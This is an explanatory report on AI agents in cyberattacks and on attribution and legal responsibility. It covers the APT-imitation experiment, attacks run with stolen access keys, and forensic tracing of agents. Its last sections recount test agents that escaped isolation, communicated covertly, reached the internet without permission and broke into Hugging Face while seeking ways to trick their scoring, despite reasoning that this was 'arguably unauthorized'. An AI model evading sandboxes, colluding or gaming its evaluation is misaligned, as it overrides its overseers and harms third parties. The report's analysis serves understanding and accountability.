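Developers cannot use any of these measures to monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own hardware. The operator still chooses targets and approves steps, but no outside company receives the requests, and there is no account to verify or ban. Downloaded models may also refuse fewer requests. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 8,608 collections of models that people had modified to weaken their safety training. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

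Hardware limits who can run capable AI models. Several of the experts thought that models that run on consumer computers are too weak for complex work, and one estimated that the most capable systems need at least eight to sixteen specialized processors. A state agency or well-funded group can buy or rent these more easily than a lone criminal can.

Some operators use a developer's model to build a system and a local model to run it. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic could see decisions about the design, including a request to let the platform compile a file on someone without checking for a warrant. It banned the account, which stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the platform further. But the finished platform runs on local models in Mali, so the ban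 did not shut it down, and Anthropic cannot see whom the service chooses to monitor.

When an attack runs on a local model, the first useful evidence may come from the victim's network, but investigators may not learn from it that an AI agent was involved. One expert told Bollinger and colleagues that corporate security teams do not record whether an attack used AI, because knowing this does not help them stop it. These attacks are therefore likely to be missing from both developers' reports and victims' statistics.

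## Can an AI-run attack be traced to a person or a state?

Investigators can still trace some attacks run by AI agents, mostly through what the people behind them chose, wrote or got wrong. Agents especially weaken one kind of clue, the technical habits that used to distinguish one group from another. Agents have less effect on the law. A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, whether a person or a machine carries out each step. When it uses a private group, its responsibility depends mainly on what it told the group to do. Leaving more decisions to an agent therefore mostly makes responsibility harder to prove, though in a few situations it also changes who is legally responsible.

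### Which clues come from people?

Technical attribution combines many weak clues. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cyber defence, investigators compare malicious programs with known ones and look for reused code and shared servers. They also consider language, cultural references, leaked documents and politics. A single well-supported finding takes weeks of work. Attackers make attribution harder by planting false clues and borrowing each other's tools.

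NotPetya, a destructive program that spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017, is a typical case of attribution. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) identifies three technical clues in the indictment. The attackers used a password-stealing tool called Mimikatz, reused disk-wiping code from the same group's earlier attacks, and relied on servers that overlapped with those used in a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. Anyone can download Mimikatz, so it proves little by itself, but the three clues together point to one group.

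Most of these clues originally came from human choices, and agents affect some more than others:

| Clue | Where it comes from | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical habits | The operators' training and preferences | The agent picks many of the techniques |
| Tools and code | Programmers who reuse their own work | The agent can rewrite a tool for each target |
| Servers and domain names | People who rent and register them | The agent can set them up, but someone still pays |
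| Language | Notes, messages and comments in code | The agent writes most of the text, but the operator's instructions remain |
| Working hours | When the operators are awake | The agent can work all night |
| Targets and use of the data | What the operators or their sponsor want | Little, as long as people make these choices |

An agent that works around the clock hides its operator's time zone from the victim, but the operator's messages still tend to follow a working day. Even in the GTG-1002 campaign, where people stepped in only occasionally, the times of their messages might have revealed when they slept. But only the developer, or someone who obtained the operators' records, could separate these messages from the agents' traffic.

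### Can an agent imitate a known group?

Security researchers call a skilled and persistent group of attackers an advanced persistent threat, or APT. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue lists the techniques researchers have linked to each group. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could reproduce these techniques and whether the results would still distinguish one group from another.

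In each run, Claude Opus 4.6 received a prompt based on the catalogue entry for one of five groups, then attacked a simulated network while another AI agent defended it. The defender had a 30-minute head start, and each run lasted about six hours. There were 20 runs, one for each combination of the five groups, two networks and two defending models.

On a simulated company network, the attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in every run. On a military network with stricter barriers between its parts, they got almost nowhere. The researchers compared the techniques used on the company network with the profile of the group each agent was imitating:

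| Group imitated | Country | Techniques used | Techniques also in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 (80%) |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 (71%) |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 (64%) |
| APT44 | Russia | 42 | 25 (60%) |
| Lazarus Group | North Korea | 38 | 21 (55%) |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups they imitated. The match percentages are weak evidence for this, because they compare each agent only with the group named in its prompt. If an agent used 40 techniques, with 28 in APT28's profile and 27 in APT29's, it would match APT28 at 70% and APT29 at 67.5%. An investigator could not tell which group it was imitating.

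The agents also used only 4 to 34% of the techniques in each profile that were possible on these networks. The researchers write elsewhere in the paper that the agents bore little resemblance to their assigned groups and that the imitation was "too generic" for anyone to tell the groups apart. The results support this conclusion better than the first one.

In all 20 runs, the agents began by scanning for machines, checking what services they offered and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attackers also took over Velociraptor, a program the defenders used to manage their computers, and sent commands through it, a tactic that none of the five profiles includes.

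Differences appeared later in the attacks, but they did not reliably show which group an agent was imitating. Balassone and colleagues treat "pass-the-hash" (logging in with a stolen scrambled password) as typical of the agent imitating APT28, but they also list it in runs that imitated Lazarus, APT41 and APT44.

### What a simulated network can show

The experiment is good evidence that one model, in one harness, tends to attack in much the same way whatever group it is imitating, but weaker evidence about agents in general. Every attacker on the company network faced the same weaknesses, including default passwords on security tools, so the network may explain some of the similarity. In a preliminary check with a different harness, two of the five profiles produced recognizable signatures.

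No human analyst tried to name the group behind a run, so the experiment doesn't measure how often investigators would be fooled. The researchers also used the attacking model to match its own logs to the catalogue, although a person checked the results. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI for cybersecurity and supplied one of the defending models.

The simulation left out some of the best clues. None of the agents used custom malware, encrypted their communication with hijacked machines or erased their traces, although several of the real groups do. More importantly, the agents attacked the same invented organisations whichever of the five groups they were imitating. Real groups choose different victims for different reasons, and people usually still make that choice.

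A group can still use an agent to plant a false flag, meaning evidence that points to another group. This used to require studying the other group's methods, but now an attacker can put a public profile of that group into a prompt. To be convincing, the attacker may also have to choose the kinds of victims the other group would, which limits what it can gain.

### Skill and stolen keys

Skill used to be a clue too, because only a state or a large criminal group could manage a complex campaign against many victims. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible. One French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, used Claude against 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets, and got inside at least 14 of them. The hacktivist also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program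 for running websites. According to Anthropic, such a campaign would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

This hacktivist also used only stolen access keys for a month. An access key is a secret code that lets software send requests to an AI model, which are billed to the key owner's account. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the developer's records point to the victim of the theft. The hacktivist's software switched between stolen keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners.

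Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did something similar. During one intrusion, they stole a victim's key, then used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. According to Anthropic, such a theft gives attackers free computing, something to sell and "cover". Banning the account stops the attack but may also cut off an innocent customer, and the developer still does not know who the attacker is.

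The operators' own mistakes still helped identify some of them. One ShinyHunters affiliate, who used "frkoo" and other aliases, exposed the address of his server and the passwords to several of his tools. He had also registered a web address that imitated the French national police, apparently as branding for a shop that sold stolen card details. Anthropic does not say whether the affiliate or an agent made the technical mistakes, but the aliases and the imitation police address are more clearly human choices.

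Anthropic traced the two undergraduates among the GTG-10007 operators to a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russian espionage partly because one operator spoke Russian and partly because the group's methods and targets fit. It also notes that public reporting connects the group with Midnight Blizzard, also called APT29. Operators' habits can therefore still support an attribution when other evidence supports the same conclusion.

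These cases do not show how often attribution succeeds, because operators who never slipped would have been harder to identify or even to notice.

### Connecting the victim's evidence with the developer's

Even when the evidence exists, it is often split between organisations. In 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and began reconstructing it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither investigation identified the source until the two were connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic that it should contact OpenAI.

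Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker for the agent to read. If an agent is harassing a company's support staff, for example, the staff can work with the police or another authorized body to put an unusual reference code in a reply. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code appears in the model developer's records. The authority then gives the developer the code and a short period to search, and the developer finds the account.

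An operator could filter out strange codes or paraphrase incoming text, so the researchers also build markers from properties that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of a page's subject, layout and style. Removing these markers makes the agent worse at its job. In their tests, plain codes worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide, and the markers built from task properties withstood attempts at evasion.

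The method identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it, so it would lead to the wrong party if the key was stolen. It also works only while the agent is reading material that the authority can influence, and it does not cover models that operators run on their own machines. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigations can already trace single incidents, but they are concerned that agents will cause more incidents than investigators can handle one at a time.

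### From an action back to its cause

Investigators can often find out much more once they have the computer an agent ran on. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. The researchers performed one action at a time, copied the disk after each and compared the copies to see which files had changed.

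The most useful files are session transcripts, which contain messages, tool calls, results and whatever reasoning the model's provider chose to reveal. Suppose an OpenClaw agent has sent a company's customer list to a stranger. An investigator could work backwards:

1. Find the tool call that sent the list. Its identification number links it to the recorded result.
2. Read the reasoning before the call to see whether the agent was responding to a message, a stored memory, a schedule or its own earlier reasoning.
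3. If it was a message, identify the sender. For messages sent through Telegram, the transcript can include the sender's name, user number and the time.
4. If it was a schedule, read the job file and its history. These show what the agent was supposed to do and when it ran.
5. If another agent delegated the task, find that agent's session and repeat the process.

When OpenClaw's main agent gives work to a subagent, the request appears in the subagent's transcript as a message from a user. An investigator who reads only that transcript could blame a person for an instruction that the main agent wrote.

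Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting each action into one of four groups: the user directly requested it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous request, the agent started it on its own, or the evidence doesn't show which of these happened. Many disputes will probably concern ambiguous requests. If the user had written "share our contacts with the new partner", the transcript would show that the message existed but not whether it covered the customer list.

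Missing records can also prevent an investigator from tracing an attack to a person. OpenClaw does not keep the complete text that the model received before each decision, and its memory files may have changed since. Many providers now release only summaries of a model's reasoning, which may leave out what influenced the decision. Rerunning the agent doesn't settle why it acted as it did either. When the researchers repeated a request for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a list of routine tasks.

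Some of the evidence disappears quickly because OpenClaw deletes its general logs after 24 hours, although deleted transcripts stay on the disk under a new name. OpenClaw can hold risky actions until someone authorizes them, but the researchers' overview of its main files lists no file dedicated to approvals.

*HANSARD* (2026), which proposes a system for recording agents' work, explains that using several agents can make it harder to establish which one caused the harm. If two agents each send out the same stolen file, it would still have leaked if only one had sent it. A test that asks whether the leak would have happened without a particular agent therefore clears both. The paper calls deliberately exploiting this effect "attribution laundering". The effect matters most when the agents belong to different operators. If one person controls them all, an investigator can trace the leak to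 that person without deciding which agent was essential.

A victim rarely has the attacker's disk, so this kind of tracing is most useful to a company investigating its own agent or to police who have seized a server. It may lead them to the person who gave the order, but whether that person acted for a state is a legal question.

### When is an attack the act of a state?

The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Lawyers generally accept most of them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A state is responsible if an act is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

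Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence services. An organ's conduct is an act of the state, even if the organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions. So if a military cyber unit runs an AI agent, a court doesn't have to ask how closely anyone supervised the agent.

Under Article 8, the conduct of private people and groups counts as a state's if they were "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. If a group depends completely on the state, the law treats it as a state organ and Article 4 applies instead.

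Mačák argues in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* that instructions, direction and control are three separate tests, and that meeting any one of them is enough. An earlier draft referred to "direction and control", but the Commission changed "and" to "or" because it did not want to require both. Many scholars still treat direction and control as a single test, and the Commission's commentary is inconsistent.

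A group acts on a state's **instructions** only if the state asked it to carry out the conduct and the group was acting as the state's subordinate. Mačák gives the example of a state that tells a university's IT department to flood a specific target with traffic. A general appeal to patriotic hackers or a shared goal is not enough. A state that deliberately gives vague instructions takes the risk that the group will interpret them broadly, but it is not responsible for acts that go beyond the task and what is incidental to it.

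Mačák interprets **direction** as continuing guidance of a subordinate. Threats or inducements might help prove the subordination. He applies this interpretation to Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel. Separate teams reportedly wrote parts of it without knowing the larger plan. A state that managed such teams over a long period might be directing them even if it did not order each act.

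In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, where the United States had supported armed rebels, the International Court of Justice required a state to have "effective control" of the particular operation in which a violation occurred. As Malik and colleagues note, the court did not consider it enough for a state to finance, organise and equip a group, select its targets and plan its operations as a whole. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test of "overall control", but the Commission's commentary follows the stricter one.

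### Two contractors and one ministry

Suppose an intelligence service has dealings with two independent contractors, and each runs an agent against the same foreign energy ministry. The first contractor approves the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data. The second gives its agent the ministry's name and comes back for the results. Under Article 8, the answer depends mainly on what the state did:

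| What the state did | Is the intrusion an act of the state? | What the first contractor's approvals add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered an intrusion into this ministry | Yes, for both contractors | Evidence of how the contractor understood the order |
| Guided a subordinate contractor over a long period, including on attacks like this one | Probably, for both | Possibly, messages in which the contractor asked the state what to do |
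| Provided money, software and help in choosing targets, but did not order this intrusion | Probably not, for either | Nothing about the state, unless its officers took part |
| Publicly urged hackers to attack the country | No, for either | Nothing |

The answers are the same for both contractors because Article 8 concerns the link between the state and the contractor, not the link between the contractor and its agent. A contractor who reviews every command may have chosen the ministry without consulting any official, while one who types a single name may be carrying out a precise order from the state.

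Approvals by the state change the legal answer. Suppose the service gave no clear order, but one of its officers decided at each stage whether the first contractor's agent could continue. Those decisions could amount to effective control of the operation. If the officer instead let the agent run without approvals, the state would have less control in the legal sense, and better evidence would not change that. The victim would then have to show that the state had instructed or directed the operation.

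Approvals can also matter when an attack spreads. Suppose the service ordered an intrusion into the ministry, but the agent also broke into a hospital on the same network. If the first contractor's employee approved that step, the state could say that the contractor knowingly exceeded its orders. With the second contractor, nobody chose the hospital, so the victim could argue that the spread was incidental to an order that an autonomous agent would carry out, especially if the order was vague. Fewer human decisions might therefore weaken the state's defence. This is an inference from the general rules, not the result of a decided case.

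### Do autonomous tools change the rules?

Legal scholars disagree about whether a state is responsible for an act that no person specifically chose. Much of the debate concerns weapons. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) cites two scholars who argued in 2016 that a state would not be responsible for a fully autonomous machine unless the state directly and effectively controlled the machine's conduct. Several others reached the opposite conclusion.

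Pacholska sides with the second group. In her view, the relevant conduct is the commander's decision to use the weapon. The commander is a state organ, so the act is attributable to the state, and nobody has to prove that the commander intended the particular result. The same reasoning applies to a military unit that releases an AI agent into a foreign network. For weapons that could change their own rules of operation, she suggests treating the machine itself as an agent of the state in the legal sense, but no court has done this.

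Pacholska's main example separates the question of whose act it was from whether the act was unlawful. A defence system at a military base mistakes fleeing villagers for attackers. In one version, the commander asks sentries to check, they confirm the threat, and the commander orders the system to fire. She argues that if the commander took every feasible precaution, this honest mistake would not violate the rule against attacking civilians. In the other version, the system fires without any such check. That attack is a violation for which the state is responsible, so removing the human decision strengthens the case against the state.

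Some rules of international law may require an intention to attack civilians, which is harder to establish when an agent chose the target. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito and Godsoe, 2026) identifies a similar difficulty in the rule that civilians lose their protection from attack while they directly participate in hostilities. The usual test requires a civilian's act to cause harm in one step. If a civilian launches an autonomous attack system and leaves, the system's later decisions come between the act and the harm.

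Saito and Godsoe conclude that much depends on how specifically the person stated the goal, which current technical governance tools do not record. Their argument is about when civilians may be attacked, so it does not limit a state's responsibility under Article 4. But the wording of the goal would also matter under Article 8, because "copy this ministry's email" is closer to an instruction for a particular act than "find something useful".

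Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) deal directly with cyber operations in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* and reach much the same conclusion as Pacholska. They hold that neither Article 4 nor Article 8 depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. In their view, autonomy instead complicates the responsibility of individuals.

They also propose treaty wording that would hold a state responsible "regardless of whether a human operator was involved in any individual targeting decision". But the state could escape responsibility if it showed that human control was good enough when it deployed the system and that the harm resulted from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Article 4 contains no such defence, so the new wording could leave victims worse off than the present rule does. The score for human control would also depend on weights that the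 researchers describe as illustrative.

### Three levels of attribution

The companion paper by Malik and colleagues, which shares four of its five authors, divides attribution into three levels, and a finding at one level doesn't settle the others. Technical attribution identifies the state whose system acted. Operational attribution identifies the unit or commander that deployed it, using a record of the authorization. Command attribution depends on whether the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones.

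The paper applies the levels to three earlier operations. The third is Volt Typhoon, a long intrusion into American infrastructure that the US government attributes to China.

| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Strong | No public record | No public record |
| NotPetya | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon | Weak | Undocumented | Impossible to resolve on public evidence |

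The levels help identify which evidence is missing. In the NotPetya case, prosecutors named GRU officers, but no public document shows who authorized a program that would spread by itself beyond Ukraine. An approval record would help most at the operational level, because it could connect a system to a named person and a date.

However, the framework requires more evidence than is needed to establish state responsibility. Article 4 requires proof that a state organ acted, which could be established without the authorization document or the commander's name. The command level comes from criminal law and concerns the commander's personal guilt. A victim state could therefore have a sound claim even without evidence for the second and third levels. Stuxnet and NotPetya also followed rules that programmers had written, so they do not test how the framework would work for an agent that plans its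 own attack.

### The legal case or the proof?

When a state's own organ carries out an attack, having fewer human decisions barely affects legal attribution, because someone in the organ still decided to use the agent and Article 4 doesn't require approval of the later steps. When a private group carries it out, fewer human decisions weaken the legal case mainly if the missing decisions were the state's own and no earlier instruction covered the attack. Otherwise the difficulty is proving the state's involvement. The Commission's articles don't set standards of evidence, and Mačák notes that international law may be unclear on how much proof a victim needs.

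Automation removes some of that proof. A team of ten has to divide up the work, report progress and ask for decisions, and each message may reveal a name or an employer. One operator with an agent has fewer colleagues to write to, and so leaves fewer of these messages. The agent's transcripts can make up for some of the loss, but they record only the operator's exchanges with the agent, and an official may have given the order elsewhere.

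GTG-10007's agents collected material in line with the priorities of state intelligence. Shared priorities are not enough to attribute an operation to a state under Article 8, and Anthropic names no agency that instructed the group. An investigator could learn more about what the operators wanted from more approvals in the agents' logs, but would need evidence of the operators' dealings with an official to attribute their work to the Chinese state.

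## Who is legally responsible when a person approved the step, or nobody did?

An organisation that uses an AI agent is usually legally responsible for the harm the agent does, whether or not an employee approved the harmful step. Courts do not treat the agent as a person whom a victim could sue or a state could punish. Approval matters more for the people inside the organisation. It can make the employee who approved the step liable, or protect them by proving that they did their job properly. When nobody approved the step, the important decisions are usually earlier ones, such as setting the agent's limits and letting it keep running.

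### What an approval record can prove

Many claims for compensation rest on negligence. The victim has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. A criminal conviction usually requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, such as intending the harm or knowingly running a serious risk of it. The details vary between countries, but an approval can serve as evidence on all four elements:

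| Element | What an approval record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Act | A certain person let this step go ahead at a certain time | Whether the person understood what the step would do |
| State of mind | What was on the screen, and any question the person asked | Whether they read it |
| Duty of care | Checking this kind of step was part of someone's job | Whether they had the time, training and information to do it |
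| Cause | The agent was waiting, so a refusal would have stopped this call | Whether the agent would have reached the same result another way |

What the approval screen showed is often more useful for judging responsibility than the fact that someone clicked "approve". If the screen showed only a harmless-looking file name, a careful person might have approved the request too. In that case, the approver was not careless, and blaming them would not explain the harm.

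Research on approval prompts could help either side in court. In Anthropic's experiment, about six in seven testers approved a dangerous command. Because courts compare a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, an approver could argue that almost anyone would have missed the danger, although a common mistake can still be careless. The same finding would count against an employer that knew about it and still relied on the prompt as its only safeguard.

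Prosecutors rarely need an approval to prove an intentional crime. The GTG-1002 operators who answered "Yes, continue" before a break-in left evidence that they knew it was about to happen. But the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates told agents to take data and apparently approved nothing afterwards. They intended the thefts just as much, and leaving the steps to a machine does not excuse them.

It is harder to convict someone whose agent commits a crime they did not ask for. The main US law on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer intentionally. An operator who merely failed to keep an agent out of someone else's network may therefore have committed no crime under that law, even if the victim can sue for negligence.

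### Three versions of the invoice case

Suppose a supplier already on file bills the company for goods it never delivered and attaches a forged delivery note. The supplier has committed fraud, and the company can try to get its money back. If the supplier has disappeared, the company bears the loss unless it can pass some of that loss on to someone else.

**A clerk approved the payment.** The agent had stopped for approval because the invoice was for €15,000. The clerk is not guilty of fraud unless they knew about the deception. The company may discipline the clerk, but whether it can recover the money from them depends on national law. German courts, for example, normally excuse employees from paying for slight carelessness, but make them pay part of the loss for ordinary negligence and most or all of it for gross negligence.

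The approval record could determine which of these applies. A clerk who approved a well-forged delivery note after checking it against the order has done little wrong. A clerk who approved a request in two seconds, when the screen showed that the delivery note was missing, is much harder to defend. A lapse is also easier to excuse in someone who answers 200 requests a month alongside other work than in someone who answers 12.

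If the fraud had instead diverted money owed to an honest supplier, the company would generally still owe that supplier. The clerk's approval would not shift the debt to the clerk, because the clerk was acting for the company.

**A manager set the limit that let the payment through.** This time the invoice was for €4,900, just below the €5,000 limit. The manager never saw it, so the question is whether the limit was reasonable when the manager set it. The American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for such questions in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

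*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

The company makes 188 small payments a month, averaging €900. If a clerk's check costs €3, checking them all costs €564. If one small payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the expected loss is 188 × 0.001 × €900, or about €169 a month, so the limit is reasonable even if the clerk would catch every fraud. But suppose the bank warns the manager that one payment in 100 is now fraudulent. The expected loss rises to €1,692, and a clerk who catches only half of the frauds saves €846, more than the checks cost. If the manager leaves the limit unchanged after the warning, the company has a much better case against the manager.

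Courts seldom have figures this precise, and many don't use the formula, but they weigh similar considerations. The date the manager learned of the danger may therefore matter as much as the date of the setting.

**Nobody reviewed the payment.** The company switched the agent on without a payment limit, and no accountant compared its payments with the bank statement. No employee made a bad approval, but the company still bears the loss. Its directors may be liable if the law made them responsible for adequate financial controls. A software vendor may also be liable if it promised a fraud check that did not work, although its contract may cap what it has to pay.

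*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical finance agent that works much like this one, and notes that the company providing the agent and the company providing the model may have different obligations. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this fragmentation of responsibility the "many hands problem". Removing the human reviewer therefore does not remove responsibility, but can make it harder for a victim to find out which company was careless.

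### Does the last person to click take the blame?

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly calls a person who takes on responsibility that belongs elsewhere a "liability sponge".

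A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly illustrates the concern. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

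Vasquez could have watched the road, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and only she faced criminal charges. The clerk in the invoice case could end up in a similar position if the company counts each click as a full review but gives the clerk too little time to do one.

Defenders of named approvers reply that someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to take care. That person may demand better information or refuse to sign. When nobody is named as responsible, each employee can assume somebody else checked.

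This reply is convincing when the named person can change how the work is done. Since 2002, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to certify their financial reports personally, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying a false one. These officers can hire more accountants or delay the report. A clerk can refuse a payment, but can't redesign the approval screen, lower the €5,000 limit or hire a second clerk. Holding the clerk responsible for a careless click encourages the clerk to read before approving, but the company has little reason to make careful reading possible unless it or a senior manager can also be held responsible.

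### Can a company argue that the AI acted alone?

After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

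The tribunal held Air Canada liable even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. It found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had relied on the answer and lost money, so the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, so the case is influential mainly as an example.

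California has put the same idea into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault. In the invoice case, the company could not defend itself against an injured supplier by saying that the agent made the decision, but it could argue that the forgery would have deceived any reasonable system of checks.

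The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive instead requires the victim to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, without having to prove that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive took effect in December 2024, but member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. It covers only products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, so the older rules still applied in early December 2026.

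Under the new directive, the effect of an approval depends on who gave it. A manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if a third party contributed to the damage. If a hospital employee approves a defective agent's harmful action, the manufacturer still owes the injured patient full compensation. But courts can reduce compensation when the victim was at fault, so someone whose home agent deletes their family photos may receive less if they carelessly approved the deletion.

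The directive would not help the company that paid the forged invoice. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of damage, including injury, damaged property and lost private data. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove negligence involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Companies and others with purely financial losses must still rely mostly on contracts and national law.

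### The break-in at Hugging Face

When the agents in OpenAI's security test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit software weaknesses. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, noted that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for the evaluation group METR. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They were looking for information in Hugging Face's systems about how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring program.

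The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that the activity was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written this and then carried on, a prosecutor would have good evidence of intent, and a court might attribute the crime to the employer. But no established rule treats an agent's reasoning as the intent of the company running it.

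The humans involved made their decisions earlier. OpenAI described many of these decisions in its technical report on the incident, and the table below lists them beside the agents' actions.

| Time in 2026 | What people at OpenAI did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| During setup | Disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and gave many agents the same login for an internal software server | Used the shared login to leave each other messages |
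| Late May | An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access | Exchanged ways to get online |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it did not need to stop | Kept control of the server until it failed on July 4 |
| July 5 to 7 | Security staff took the server offline, closed the known weaknesses and removed the shared login from new work. The tests then resumed | Found another flaw and were back on the internet by July 8 |

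The advice of June 27 is the closest thing in this sequence to an approval, because someone looked at what the agents were doing and let them continue. But blaming only the on-call staff would make them a moral crumple zone, since other people had chosen the safeguards, the shared login and the tasks. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

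Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, criticizes the decision to rely on an assessment made when the test began. He thinks each new ability an agent acquires should prompt a new decision about whether to continue the task (as reported in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*). By that standard, the discovery that agents had taken control of a server called for reassessing the whole test as well as repairing the server.

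### California's argument that OpenAI should have seen it coming

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

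California argues that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that the company's practices are a public nuisance, a danger to the community that a court can order someone to end. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

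For the claim about misleading statements, the relevant human acts are the company's assurances that it tested its models under strict control. For the nuisance claim, they are the decisions to run the tests and keep running them. Neither claim depends on finding a person who chose Hugging Face as a target.

Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it would happen. That weakens OpenAI's best argument on foreseeability, which is that the agents escaped in July through a flaw nobody had known about, after its staff had closed the earlier one. By July 7, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal server. Someone who knew both facts could have predicted that the agents might escape again, though perhaps not that they would attack a particular company.

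It is less clear that anyone in charge knew both facts. OpenAI states that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. On-call staff had identified the board a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In a case about carelessness, the failure to pass on the information may be evidence against the company, because the test is what it should have known. In a case that required intent, it would be much harder to establish a guilty state of mind from what several employees separately knew.

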